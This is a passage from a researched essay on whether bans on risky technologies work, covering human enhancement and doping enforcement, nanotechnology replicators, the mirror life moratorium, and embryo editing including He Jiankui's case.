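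The test's most important limit is the size of the change. Bostrom and Ord concede that it gives a less definite answer when the change is very large, and very large changes are what Fukuyama and the treaty's drafters feared. They try to extend the test to such changes by repeating the poison story. Each new poison calls for another therapy, and each time the poison fades people end up a little more intelligent, until they are far above the present level. It is hard to say at which step somebody should have refused. Fukuyama warned about this kind of series of small, reasonable steps, which Bostrom and Ord present as beneficial. His objection doesn't depend on naming the step to refuse, because small changes can add up to a difference in kind even if no single step makes it, as with the heap of sand that Lin and Allhoff describe.

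### The freedom to enhance and the duty to share

Some philosophers think enhancement is a duty as well as a freedom. The British philosopher John Harris saw no moral difference between a treatment that restores health and one that goes beyond it, so long as both do people good. Vaccination, for example, already gives healthy people immunity they would not otherwise have. He thought a democracy should leave people free to improve themselves unless somebody can show real harm. Julian Savulescu argued that parents have a moral obligation to select the best child they can, though they remain free to ignore it. Bostrom and Ord note that this obligation would apply even if society gained nothing.

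Harris puts the burden of proof on those who would forbid enhancement, while the treaty's drafters put it on those who would allow it. Lin and Allhoff doubt that it matters much which side bears the burden. Both sides have drawn up long lists of benefits and harms, and somebody has to weigh them in either case.

Buchanan prefers regulation to prohibition. In a book on genetics and justice, he and three co-authors argued that the old eugenics was wrong chiefly because its burdens fell on the weak and the poor, whom governments sterilised and segregated. A programme that shared its benefits fairly might avoid that injustice. In later work he compared enhancement to literacy, which benefits others as well as those who have it, and wanted institutions to spread useful enhancements quickly to people who could not pay. Bostrom and Ord suggest that allowing an enhancement may be better than banning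 it, and that offering it through public health care may be better still.

Annas and colleagues called equal access "pie in the sky". By their figures, fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to modern medicine, and more than 40 million Americans had no health insurance. This is a fair answer to anyone who promises enhancement for everybody, but a weaker argument for a ban, because governments allow many treatments that most of the world cannot afford.

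A ban might also make access less equal. The rich could travel abroad or pay black-market prices, so the ban would stop mainly those who could afford neither. Lin and Allhoff reply that nobody would legalise the sexual abuse of children just because wealthy offenders can travel abroad for it. This reply supports a ban if enhancement is wrong in itself, as Sandel believes, but it is a weaker defence for Fukuyama, whose complaint is about inequality. If a ban cut the share of enhanced people from 30% to 1%, ordinary people would lose far fewer jobs and university places to the enhanced. But the remaining 1% would mostly be rich already, and they would have the advantage to themselves.

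### Where treatment ends

Most of these writers would allow treatment, so they need to distinguish it from enhancement. Lin and Allhoff describe two ways to do this. The philosopher Norman Daniels counts an intervention as therapy if it restores or preserves a level of functioning that is normal for the species. The bioethicist Eric Juengst defines therapy as aimed at diseases that damage health, and enhancement as aimed at improvements unrelated to health.

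Human growth hormone shows how hard either definition is to apply. According to Sandel, American regulators first approved it in the 1980s for children who make too little of it. It also makes healthy children taller. Some parents asked why it should matter whether a boy is short because he lacks a hormone or because his parents are short, when other people treat him the same way. Doctors began to prescribe it for healthy short children, and by 1996 these unapproved uses accounted for 40% of prescriptions. The manufacturer Eli Lilly later persuaded regulators to approve it for healthy children in the shortest 1%, which for boys meant an expected adult height below five feet three inches. A height limit is easy to enforce, but it doesn't justify refusing the hormone to a boy just above it.

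The line between treatment and enhancement is a moral problem because two people with the same need can fall on opposite sides of it, and an enforcement problem because the same product serves both purposes. Stimulants help children with attention disorders to concentrate, and they do the same for healthy students, some of whom borrow or buy pills from classmates before exams. The drugs are legal to make and widely sold in pharmacies. A government could ban them and deprive patients, or allow them and try to find out who is really ill. It cannot easily restrict them by controlling a scarce ingredient, as it can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium.

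Genetic treatments raise the same difficulty. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania developed a gene that, when injected into mice, reversed muscle loss and also strengthened healthy muscle. They hoped to help elderly people who can no longer move about, and athletes soon took an interest. The treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted avoids the problem by forbidding every deliberate heritable change, whatever its purpose. That gives prosecutors a clear rule, but it also forbids parents to remove a hereditary disease and leaves adults free to enhance themselves.

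### The doping ban

Sports authorities have tried for decades to enforce the line between treatment and enhancement. The World Anti-Doping Agency publishes a yearly list of forbidden substances and methods, and laboratories test athletes' urine and blood for them. For many athletes, officials also keep a biological passport, a record of blood values over time that they check for signs of doping. In the United States, athletes in the highest risk group must be available for testing during a one-hour window every day, according to *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (2024).

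An athlete who needs a banned drug for an illness can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. A panel of doctors checks that the athlete has the illness, that no permitted treatment would work as well, and that the drug is unlikely to do more than restore normal health. The panel in effect applies Daniels' definition one patient at a time. This is workable for elite athletes, who are few and must cooperate if they want to compete, but it would be far harder to do for everyone who might ask a doctor for a stimulant.

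The number of athletes caught by drug tests may be very different from the number who dope. Athletes also have good reason to lie if asked directly. Researchers therefore use randomized response, which lets athletes answer honestly without revealing whether they have doped. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* (2016) describes the original version. Each athlete secretly rolls a die, and the result decides which of two statements they answer, "I have used doping substances" or "I never have used doping substances". The researcher sees only "true" or "not true" and doesn't know which statement the athlete answered.

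The researcher can still work out the total. Suppose that the die selects the first statement with probability *p*, and that a share *d* of the athletes have doped. The share who answer "true" will be

*pd* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

If *p* is two thirds and 44% have doped, then 48% will answer "true". If nobody has doped, 33% will. The die protects respondents but adds noise, so the margin of error in this example is about three times as wide as it would be if everyone answered a direct question honestly. But people often don't answer sensitive questions honestly, and a meta-analysis cited in *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* (2022) found that randomized response gave more valid estimates than direct questions.

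The psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes with a variant of this method at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan Arab Games, and published the results in 2018. Some athletes, chosen at random, answered a harmless question about a birthday instead. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (2026), the survey estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan Arab Games had doped in the year before the survey. Tests at the same events were positive for 0.5% and 3.6%.

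Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, challenged these estimates using answers that athletes at the same events had given to a different kind of question. In the single sample count, athletes see the doping question alongside four harmless ones and report only how many of the five they would answer yes to. About half of people would answer yes to each harmless question, so the average total should be two plus the share who have doped. This method gave much lower figures.

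| Event in 2011 | Randomized response | Single sample count | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Championships | 43.6% | 21.2% | 0.5% |
| Pan Arab Games | 57.1% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The two methods even disagree about which event had more doping. One possible explanation is that some athletes hurried through the first survey and answered at random, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. That can't be the whole story. If the true rate at the World Championships was 21%, nearly four fifths of the athletes would have had to answer at random to produce 43.6%, and random answers alone would not push the Pan Arab figure above 50%. (Athletes who ticked "yes" without reading could.)

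The single sample count would underestimate doping by eight percentage points if only 48% of athletes, instead of 50%, truthfully answered yes to each harmless question. Athletes who left doping out of their totals would lower the estimate further. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) revisited the comparison between the methods, but neither can be checked against the true rate because nobody knows it.

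Newer figures from other groups are lower. The 2024 study of American elite athletes estimated that between 6.5% and 9.2% had used a forbidden substance or method in the past year. It relied on athletes' own reports, which the researchers expect to understate doping somewhat. An earlier survey of about 3,000 triathletes, many of them amateurs, used indirect questions and estimated that 13% had taken drugs to improve their physical performance and 15% to improve their mental performance.

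Even the lowest estimates for the 2011 events are well above the share of positive tests. At the World Championships, the tests caught about one doper in 87 by the higher estimate and one in 42 by the lower. At the Pan Arab Games, the figures are one in 16 and one in three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the laboratories, since the surveys asked about a whole year and many drugs leave the body within days or weeks. But an athlete deciding whether to dope would care about the chance of getting caught, which was small at a championship.

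### Competitions and clinics without the ban

The founders of the Enhanced Games proposed to let athletes dope openly. They planned to hold the first edition in Las Vegas in May 2026, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. They offered $1 million to anyone who beat the world record in the 100-metre sprint or the 50-metre freestyle. They said competitors would be under medical supervision and use drugs that American regulators had already approved for patients.

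In a trial in February 2025, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev took such drugs and swam the 50-metre freestyle in 20.89 seconds, 0.02 seconds faster than the record set in 2009. He also wore a swimsuit that the sport's rules forbid, so the drugs may not fully explain his time. That June, World Aquatics, which governs swimming, responded with a rule that lets it bar anyone who takes part in events that allow such drugs from its own competitions. Exclusion from world championships is a serious penalty for most swimmers, and World Aquatics can impose it without detecting a drug.

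People who are not athletes can go abroad for unapproved gene therapies. In 2015 Elizabeth Parrish, who runs the American company BioViva, received two experimental therapies intended to slow ageing in Colombia. Another company, Minicircle, has offered a gene therapy for about $25,000 in Próspera, a business zone in Honduras that writes many of its own regulations. The treatment delivers the gene for follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson has had it. Neither company has shown in a large controlled trial that its treatment works.

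These clinics fit the circumvention argument closely. The treatments are for sale, the customers are mostly people who can afford to travel, and their own governments do little to stop them. So far, though, the clinics have little relevance to the transhumanist outcome, because the therapies alter cells in an adult's body, the changes aren't meant to pass to children, and the customers seem to be few.

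### What a widely evaded ban can still do

A ban that many people break may still limit how much they break it. Athletes who want to pass a test and keep the readings in their biological passport steady have to take smaller doses, or stop earlier, than they otherwise would. The women's world records in the shot put and the discus date from 1987 and 1988, before testing between competitions became common, and both still stood in 2025. This is only suggestive, since records depend on many things, but it would be surprising for them to last this long if athletes had kept doping as heavily and with better drugs.

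The ban probably also deters some athletes from doping at all. Even on the highest estimate for the World Championships, more than half of the athletes had not doped in the past year, in a sport where a small advantage can make a career. Nobody knows how many of them would have doped if the rules had allowed it. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* predicted more doping in sports that officials class as high-risk, but found no difference. It suggests that heavier testing in those sports may have worked. Alternatively, officials may have misjudged the risks, or athletes under closer watch may have been less willing to admit doping.

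Evasion also harms athletes. Those who dope in secret do so without a doctor's supervision, and those who obey the rules can lose to those who don't. Savulescu and others have therefore proposed that officials test whether an athlete's physical condition is safe, regardless of which drugs the athlete has taken. Cyclists, for example, could raise their red blood cell level by any means up to a safe limit, which a blood test can check. But almost every serious competitor would then have to go up to the limit, including those who would rather take nothing. Those athletes may still be better off with a badly enforced ban than with none.

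Governments would have fewer tools to enforce a general ban on enhancement than sport has. Athletes accept random blood tests and report their whereabouts because they want to compete, but few citizens would accept the same conditions in order to work. The temptation would usually be weaker, though, because most people gain less from a slightly better body than a sprinter does. Heritable changes would be easier to police than pills, because parents need a fertility clinic to make them, and governments can license and inspect clinics.

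## Nanotechnology and self-replicating organisms, 2003 to 2026

Human enhancement would change humanity over many births, giving governments time to respond, but a machine that copied itself in the wild might leave them almost none. In the early 2000s, people worried about such machines proposed either halting a large part of nanotechnology or forbidding only machines able to multiply outside controlled conditions. Since 2024, biologists have faced a similar choice over mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

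### The assembler and runaway copying

Drexler's molecular assembler would position reactive molecules precisely, so that each reaction added a few atoms where the design called for them. With the right instructions, it might build a computer, an engine or another assembler. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, calls a machine an autonomous replicator if it contains both the equipment and the instructions to build a copy of itself. Such a machine could replicate out of control, a disaster popularly called "grey goo", only if it could also find energy and raw material in its surroundings.

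A short calculation shows why people took the idea seriously. Suppose that a replicator weighs 10^−15 kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself every 20 minutes, about as fast as gut bacteria divide in ideal conditions. After *n* doublings there are 2^*n* replicators. The dry matter in all living things weighs very roughly 10^15 kilograms, so the replicators would equal it when

2^*n* = 10^30, or *n* ≈ 100.

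A hundred doublings take about 33 hours. After 50, the population would still weigh only about a kilogram, so people might not notice it until it was too late.

Bacteria already copy themselves this fast, but they haven't consumed the world because they run out of food, other organisms eat them, and those in the middle of a colony can't reach new food. Replicators would face the same crowding, so a patch of them would grow mainly at its edges and take far longer than 33 hours to spread. The scenario also requires a machine that can digest most living tissue and has no effective enemies.

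### What the ETC Group and the Foresight Institute wanted to stop

The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, had helped to keep genetically modified products out of Europe and Africa. In *The Big Down* (2003), it asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. These are substances with structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, and they can behave differently from the same substances in bulk. Some were already on sale in cosmetics and coatings, but regulators in rich countries had no policy on their safety. The group said that practically nothing was known about how these materials might build up in the body.

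The group also wanted work on molecular manufacturing to stop, "even in the laboratory", until society had broadly understood and assessed the technology. The group put the burden of proof on developers and proposed an international convention to evaluate new technologies.

Only four of the 80 pages in the ETC Group's report discuss molecular manufacturing, according to the group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003). The rest deal with matters such as health, jobs and corporate monopolies. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), nanotechnology officials and observers thought the report raised important questions but made misguided recommendations. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) objected to halting all nanotechnology research, but the ETC Group had not asked for a halt that broad.

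The Foresight Institute had already drafted a much narrower rule. Drexler, Merkle and others began work on its guidelines at a workshop in California in February 1999, and Joy later suggested adding an insurance requirement. The version of June 2000 would forbid artificial replicators that could copy themselves "in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Designers could, for example, make a replicator depend on a fuel that doesn't exist in nature, or program it to stop working on a set date. They could also prevent it from evolving by encrypting its instructions so that any copying error would scramble them.

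The guidelines were voluntary. They were modeled on the safety rules for recombinant DNA that followed the Asilomar conference. Many privately funded laboratories obeyed those rules even though they didn't have to.

| Activity | ETC Group | Foresight Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Selling new nanomaterials | Halt until assessed | Allow |
| Laboratory work on molecular manufacturing | Halt until assessed | Allow, with safeguards |
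| Building replicators that work only in controlled conditions | Halt until assessed | Allow, with safeguards |
| Building replicators that could multiply in the wild | Halt until assessed | Forbid |

Only the last row concerns runaway copying, and there the Foresight Institute's rule is the stricter one, because it has no provision for ending.

The ETC Group had good reason to worry about ordinary nanomaterials. Jacobstein agreed that people might inhale the particles, that some might pass from the blood into the brain, and that most safety laws ignored how substances change at that size. Years later, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* still found many shortcomings in the legislation. But this kind of harm builds up through many exposures, and regulators can test one material at a time and withdraw the dangerous ones. A ban on all nanomaterials would also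 be hard to define. Jacobstein notes that if size were the only criterion, most of chemistry would count as nanotechnology.

The Foresight Institute used a version of the circumvention argument, saying that a general ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Jacobstein's later version of the guidelines cites massive violations of the Biological Weapons Convention and adds that mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is far easier to get than the material for a bomb.

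That is a serious objection when one breach could be catastrophic, but it also applies to the guidelines. Somebody who wanted to release a replicator would ignore a voluntary rule too, and Jacobstein conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He proposed developing defences that work like an immune system. Like Joy, he recognised that such a system might attack the wrong thing, but he thought engineers could reduce the risk with several layers of protection.

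### Whether anyone could build an assembler

All of this assumed that an assembler was possible. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules, thought it was impossible. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters in which Smalley and Drexler argued about it.

Smalley had raised two objections in 2001. An assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but the fingers would themselves be made of atoms and would be too fat to fit into so small a space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

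Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole molecules, whose bonds would hold their atoms in place. He compared assemblers to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, and to ribosomes, the cell structures that build proteins.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that the known ones work in water. A machine that depended on them couldn't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant to do without water, he would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

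Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in the right positions and keep them away from everything else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually not be the desired one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short.

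Neither man settled the question. Smalley was right that nobody had demonstrated the chemistry, but that doesn't prove it impossible. Drexler had theoretical calculations and no working device. Both wanted the research to continue, but they disagreed about the effects of discussing the danger. Smalley accused Drexler and his colleagues of having "scared our children" and feared that such talk would reduce public support for nanotechnology. Drexler thought that denying the danger would produce a worse backlash later.

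The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), an independent assessment requested by the US Congress, found that molecules can assemble themselves into useful materials and simple devices, and that manufacturers already rely on this process. Complex products are harder to make this way because simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes. If each of *n* parts goes wrong with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the share of flawless products is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With 10,000 parts and one error in a thousand, only about one product in 22,000 would be flawless. Living cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting parts and correcting errors along the way.

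The committee found no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. Researchers had already used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out each step of a simple chemical reaction, and had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. But these experiments were slow and difficult, and nobody had built the tools that Drexler's designs required. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

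### Factories without free-living replicators

By then Drexler had concluded that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, describes a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that machines that couldn't copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. Drexler complained that fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues, such as competition between countries.

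A molecular factory could work like an ordinary one, with small machines making parts that larger machines join together. A machine taken out of the factory would stop working, like a light bulb pulled from its socket, in Jacobstein's comparison. The factory as a whole could make the parts for another factory, so production might grow very quickly. But each factory would need power, materials and instructions.

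If Phoenix and Drexler were right, the Foresight Institute's rule would hardly burden manufacturers, and few would have a reason to break it. A free-living replicator is of very little use to anyone but an attacker. Jacobstein thought terrorists might be able to build one, but only with considerable difficulty. The rule also did not address factories that could make cheap conventional weapons in huge quantities, which Jacobstein counted among the main risks of molecular manufacturing.

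Nobody had built a molecular assembler by late 2026, though Joy had expected one by 2020. Ordinary nanotechnology has become part of daily life. Computer chips contain structures far smaller than 100 nanometres, and tiny fatty particles carry the genetic material in some Covid-19 vaccines.

No government adopted a broad ban on nanotechnology either, so we can't learn from this case whether such a ban would have held. Drexler's 1986 prediction that suppression would favour the least scrupulous also remains untested for the technology he had in mind. The case doesn't show that the fears were foolish, since an assembler may still prove possible.

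A long, broad halt to new nanomaterials might have delayed useful medicines and electronics without making a free-living replicator much less likely, because nanomaterials and replicators have little in common. The ETC Group asked for a halt only until governments had assessed the risks, so a quick assessment would have kept the delay short, but a slow one might have held up a whole industry.

### Why scientists gave up on mirror life

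Smalley's objections apply to machines that work without water. They do not rule out the danger from engineered life, which needs only the chemistry that cells already use.

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things nearly always use the same form of each; all known life, for example, has right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some biologists were trying to until recently. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded such work, some of it as late as 2019.

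In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. They thought someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years.

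Immune systems evolved to recognise ordinary germs by the shapes of their molecules and might respond poorly to reversed shapes, so a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Many antibiotics might also fail. In the wild, the viruses and microscopic predators that keep bacteria in check might be unable to infect or digest a mirror bacterium. It would struggle to feed on much of what other organisms produce, but some bacteria live on simple nutrients that have no left or right form. A single release might therefore cause this harm, as with a free-living replicator.

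Katarzyna Adamala, the paper's first author, stopped her laboratory's work on mirror cells, according to illuminem. The danger was the main reason for such decisions, but they were easier to make because researchers could keep most of the benefits without the organism. Mirror versions of proteins tend to last longer in the body, which makes them promising drugs, and chemists can make small ones without a mirror organism. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, says in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse.

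*A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that some people see mirror organisms as an attractive way to manufacture goods or medicines, because viruses could not infect the organisms, while others think nobody should create them.

The size of the danger is also in dispute. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak. Short chains of mirror amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and he thinks chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant germs to be a greater threat.

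These are good reasons to doubt the worst predictions, but they aren't evidence of safety. An immune system that responds to a short chain of amino acids might still fail to stop a whole bacterium that keeps multiplying. Antibiotics would also do little for forests, crops or wild animals. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, and others offer grants for experiments that could reduce the uncertainty without making a mirror bacterium.

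### Where to draw the line in mirror biology

Nearly all the scientists involved agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium now, but they disagree about the research that leads up to it. John Evans and four co-authors point out in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the warning in *Science* gave little guidance on which earlier steps researchers should avoid. *Nature* carried two articles on the question in one week in September 2025, and meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies were due to discuss it the same month, according to *Mirror Life* (2025).

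Much of the argument is about mirror ribosomes. A working one could make mirror proteins far more easily than chemists can, but it would also be an essential part of any mirror cell. Building one would be very hard, because a ribosome contains more than 50 proteins and long strands of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. As of July 2026, nobody had made even an ordinary ribosome from scratch that worked well enough to support a cell.

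Some researchers think a mirror ribosome would be a useful tool and still far from a living thing. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. Oehm warns against placing the limit just before the final step, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. A limit at an earlier step gives more protection but forbids more useful work, which was also a problem with the ETC Group's proposal. In this case, though, scientists can at least name the dangerous product and work backwards from it.

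Fady has proposed starting with a global moratorium on research that explicitly aims to create mirror cells, and leaving the harder cases to a series of international conferences. Few scientists would object, since no group is known to be pursuing that aim. But a rule based on a researcher's stated aim is easy to evade, because someone can describe the same experiments as drug research. The Biological Weapons Convention, which also depends on intent, has a similar weakness.

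Evans and colleagues suggest points at which researchers would stop and think before going further. A reply, Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, objects that this works for legitimate scientists but overlooks people who might build mirror organisms to release them. Restraint among the leading laboratories still gives some protection against such people, as Joy had argued about biological weapons, because an attacker would have to solve the remaining problems alone. The protection is weaker if other research solves those problems anyway. For example, biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and their methods might one day work with mirror parts.

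The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisory board raised the same concern in March 2026. Laboratories had already made several basic mirror components, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and the board expected further progress to lower the cost of making a mirror organism and increase the number of people who might try. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is meant to recommend how governments and scientific bodies could prevent such attempts. Its four chairs include the head of a Chinese research institute and the president of the European Research Council.

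One option is for companies that make DNA to order to supply short pieces of mirror DNA but refuse to make anything close to a whole genome. That would not affect most drug research, and it could restrain malicious customers as well as careless ones. It would work best while only a few suppliers can make mirror DNA. Another option is to use the Biological Weapons Convention to ban research on mirror cells, though the convention still has no inspectors.

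As of July 2026 these were still proposals, and the halt was voluntary. As in the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, the people best able to do the work asked everyone to stop and gave up projects of their own. But the earlier halt lasted about seven months, while this one may have to last for decades. It is easy to keep for now because nobody knows how to make a mirror cell, but it will be harder to keep if someone learns how.

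## Embryo editing, 2015 to 2026: a ban broken once and now contested

In 2015 a group in Guangzhou published the first attempt to edit human embryos. Dozens of countries forbid heritable genome editing, meaning changes to DNA that descendants would inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway, and by 2026 a few companies hoped to do it legally.

### How CRISPR and base editing work

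CRISPR-Cas9, which scientists turned into an editing tool in 2012, works as follows:

1. A short strand of RNA, designed to match the target gene, guides a protein called Cas9 to that gene.
2. Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA.
3. The cell repairs the cut. It may join the ends carelessly, which usually disables the gene, or it may copy a correct version that the scientist has supplied.

CRISPR lets a scientist choose where to cut DNA but gives little control over the repair, and early embryos repair such cuts badly. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University fertilised healthy eggs with sperm that carried a mutation for blindness, then used CRISPR to cut out the mutation. The researchers hoped that each embryo would copy the mother's healthy gene. According to Zimmer (2026) in The New York Times, the repair failed in about half of the embryos. Some lost long stretches of DNA,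 and others lost the whole chromosome.

Base editing, which David Liu's group at Harvard introduced in 2016, changes single DNA letters without cutting both strands. The version that Egli later used converts an A into a substance that the cell reads as G. It also nicks the opposite strand, and the cell repairs the nick by copying the edited strand, which makes the change permanent. The study's first author explains in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that embryos repair a nick far more reliably than a full break.

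### Stray edits and mixed embryos

Egli's laboratory posted its base editing results in June 2026 in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes editing PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin. None of the 19 embryos injected with the editor as RNA instructions got past the first few divisions, but about a third of those injected with it as a finished protein reached the later stages, and some looked normal.

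An editor can also change other DNA that resembles its target. The guide for the haemoglobin genes led to stray edits at 11 of 14 suspected sites, and the editor changed about 37% of the DNA at the worst site. The PCSK9 guide led to only one known stray edit, in fewer than 1% of cases. A clinic could therefore avoid most stray edits by choosing its guides well, but it would have to test a new guide for nearly every mutation it wanted to correct.

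Mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells differ genetically from one another, is harder to avoid. Most of the fertilised eggs had already copied their chromosomes when the researchers injected them, so each contained four copies of PCSK9. In the 77 cells they examined after using the protein, the editor had changed about 73% of the copies. If it changes each copy independently at that rate, it will change all four in only about 28% of eggs (0.73^4). Seven of the nine embryos checked for mosaicism were mosaics. Editing within about five to twelve hours of fertilisation, before the egg copies its chromosomes, might prevent mosaicism.

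Clinics can't reliably screen out mosaic embryos. They can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those cells come from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta. If 10% of an embryo's cells carry a harmful error and the clinic tests five, it will miss the error 59% of the time (0.9^5), even if the outer cells are a fair sample of those that form the body.

The June preprint reported no chromosome damage at the target sites in any of 117 cells. That result is statistically compatible with damage in up to about 2.5% of cells, or more if cells from the same embryo tend to be damaged together. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, the version that *Nature* published in September found that base editing did cause large deletions, though much less often than CRISPR. Egli concluded that it is "currently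 not possible" to use the method safely to give couples healthy children.

He also doubts that anyone could make many edits at once, and told Zimmer that three or four in one embryo might be feasible, "maybe even five". Hundreds or thousands of genes influence traits such as height and intelligence, so present methods could not alter a child enough to bring the transhumanist outcome much closer.

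### The rules in Europe, America and China

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, the human rights treaty to which its cloning protocol belongs, opened for signature in 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of descendants. It therefore forbids heritable editing even to remove a fatal disease. About 30 countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany rely on their own laws instead. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with genetically modified embryos, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted such pregnancies.

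The United States relies on a rider, a passage of roughly 100 words that Congress attaches to the yearly spending bill. It blocks heritable editing through the rules on experimental medicine:

1. A doctor who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo needs permission from the FDA for a clinical trial.
2. Normally a trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.
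3. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging any application that involves such embryos, and it treats the application as never received.
4. The 30 days therefore never start, and a doctor who goes ahead breaks the ordinary law on unapproved treatments.

The rider expires with the spending bill, so Congress has to renew it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. If Congress let it lapse, the FDA could consider applications but could still refuse them. The rider is formally a series of one-year moratoriums, but it has worked like a ban for about a decade. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, says in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* that it has "held a line" and bought time for debate.

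Neither the rider nor Article 13 forbids all laboratory work on embryos. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* describes how a Cambridge-led team used base editing to disable the gene NANOG and found that human embryos need it to form the cells that become the body. In the United States, a separate provision denies federal money to research on human embryos. Egli's laboratory has therefore used private money, and Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells embryo screening, will support its next experiments. Withholding public money may have slowed the research, but it has also given more influence to funders who hope to sell the result.

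Patent holders can also restrict embryo editing. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and many other CRISPR tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use to modify the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos). A start-up that ignored this could face a lawsuit as well as action by the FDA, although a clinic in a country where the institute has no patents would face less legal risk.

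When He Jiankui began his work, China had only ministry rules against using genetically modified embryos for reproduction, and they carried no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, putting an edited or cloned human embryo into a womb has been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

### He Jiankui's breach

He worked at a university in Shenzhen and had little clinical experience. Starting in 2017, he recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV needs to enter most of the cells it infects. A few people inherit a broken version of the gene and resist infection.

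The couples did not need this treatment, because clinics could already wash sperm to prevent a father with HIV from infecting the child. He Jiankui's own data also suggested that none of the edits exactly matched the natural protective variant, that one of the first two children still had a working copy of CCR5, and that the embryos may have been mosaics.

The rules were fairly easy to evade. Chinese investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval. Because people with HIV could not legally have fertility treatment in China, he also arranged for other men to give blood in place of the fathers. The system depended on hospital staff and ethics committees to detect such deception, but they failed to do so.

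Several American scientists had heard of He's plans or of the pregnancy. Some told him they disapproved, but none alerted the public. Bill Joy had hoped that scientists would expose colleagues who broke the rules, but those who knew seem to have treated this case as a private disagreement.

The secret came out largely because He wanted credit. He had prepared videos, given the Associated Press advance access and entered the trial in a public register, where a reporter for MIT Technology Review found it. The story broke on 25 November 2018, just before a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong where He was due to speak. The twin girls had already been born, and a third edited child was later born to another couple. A scientist who didn't want recognition might have kept the experiment secret, since an edited child looks like any other.

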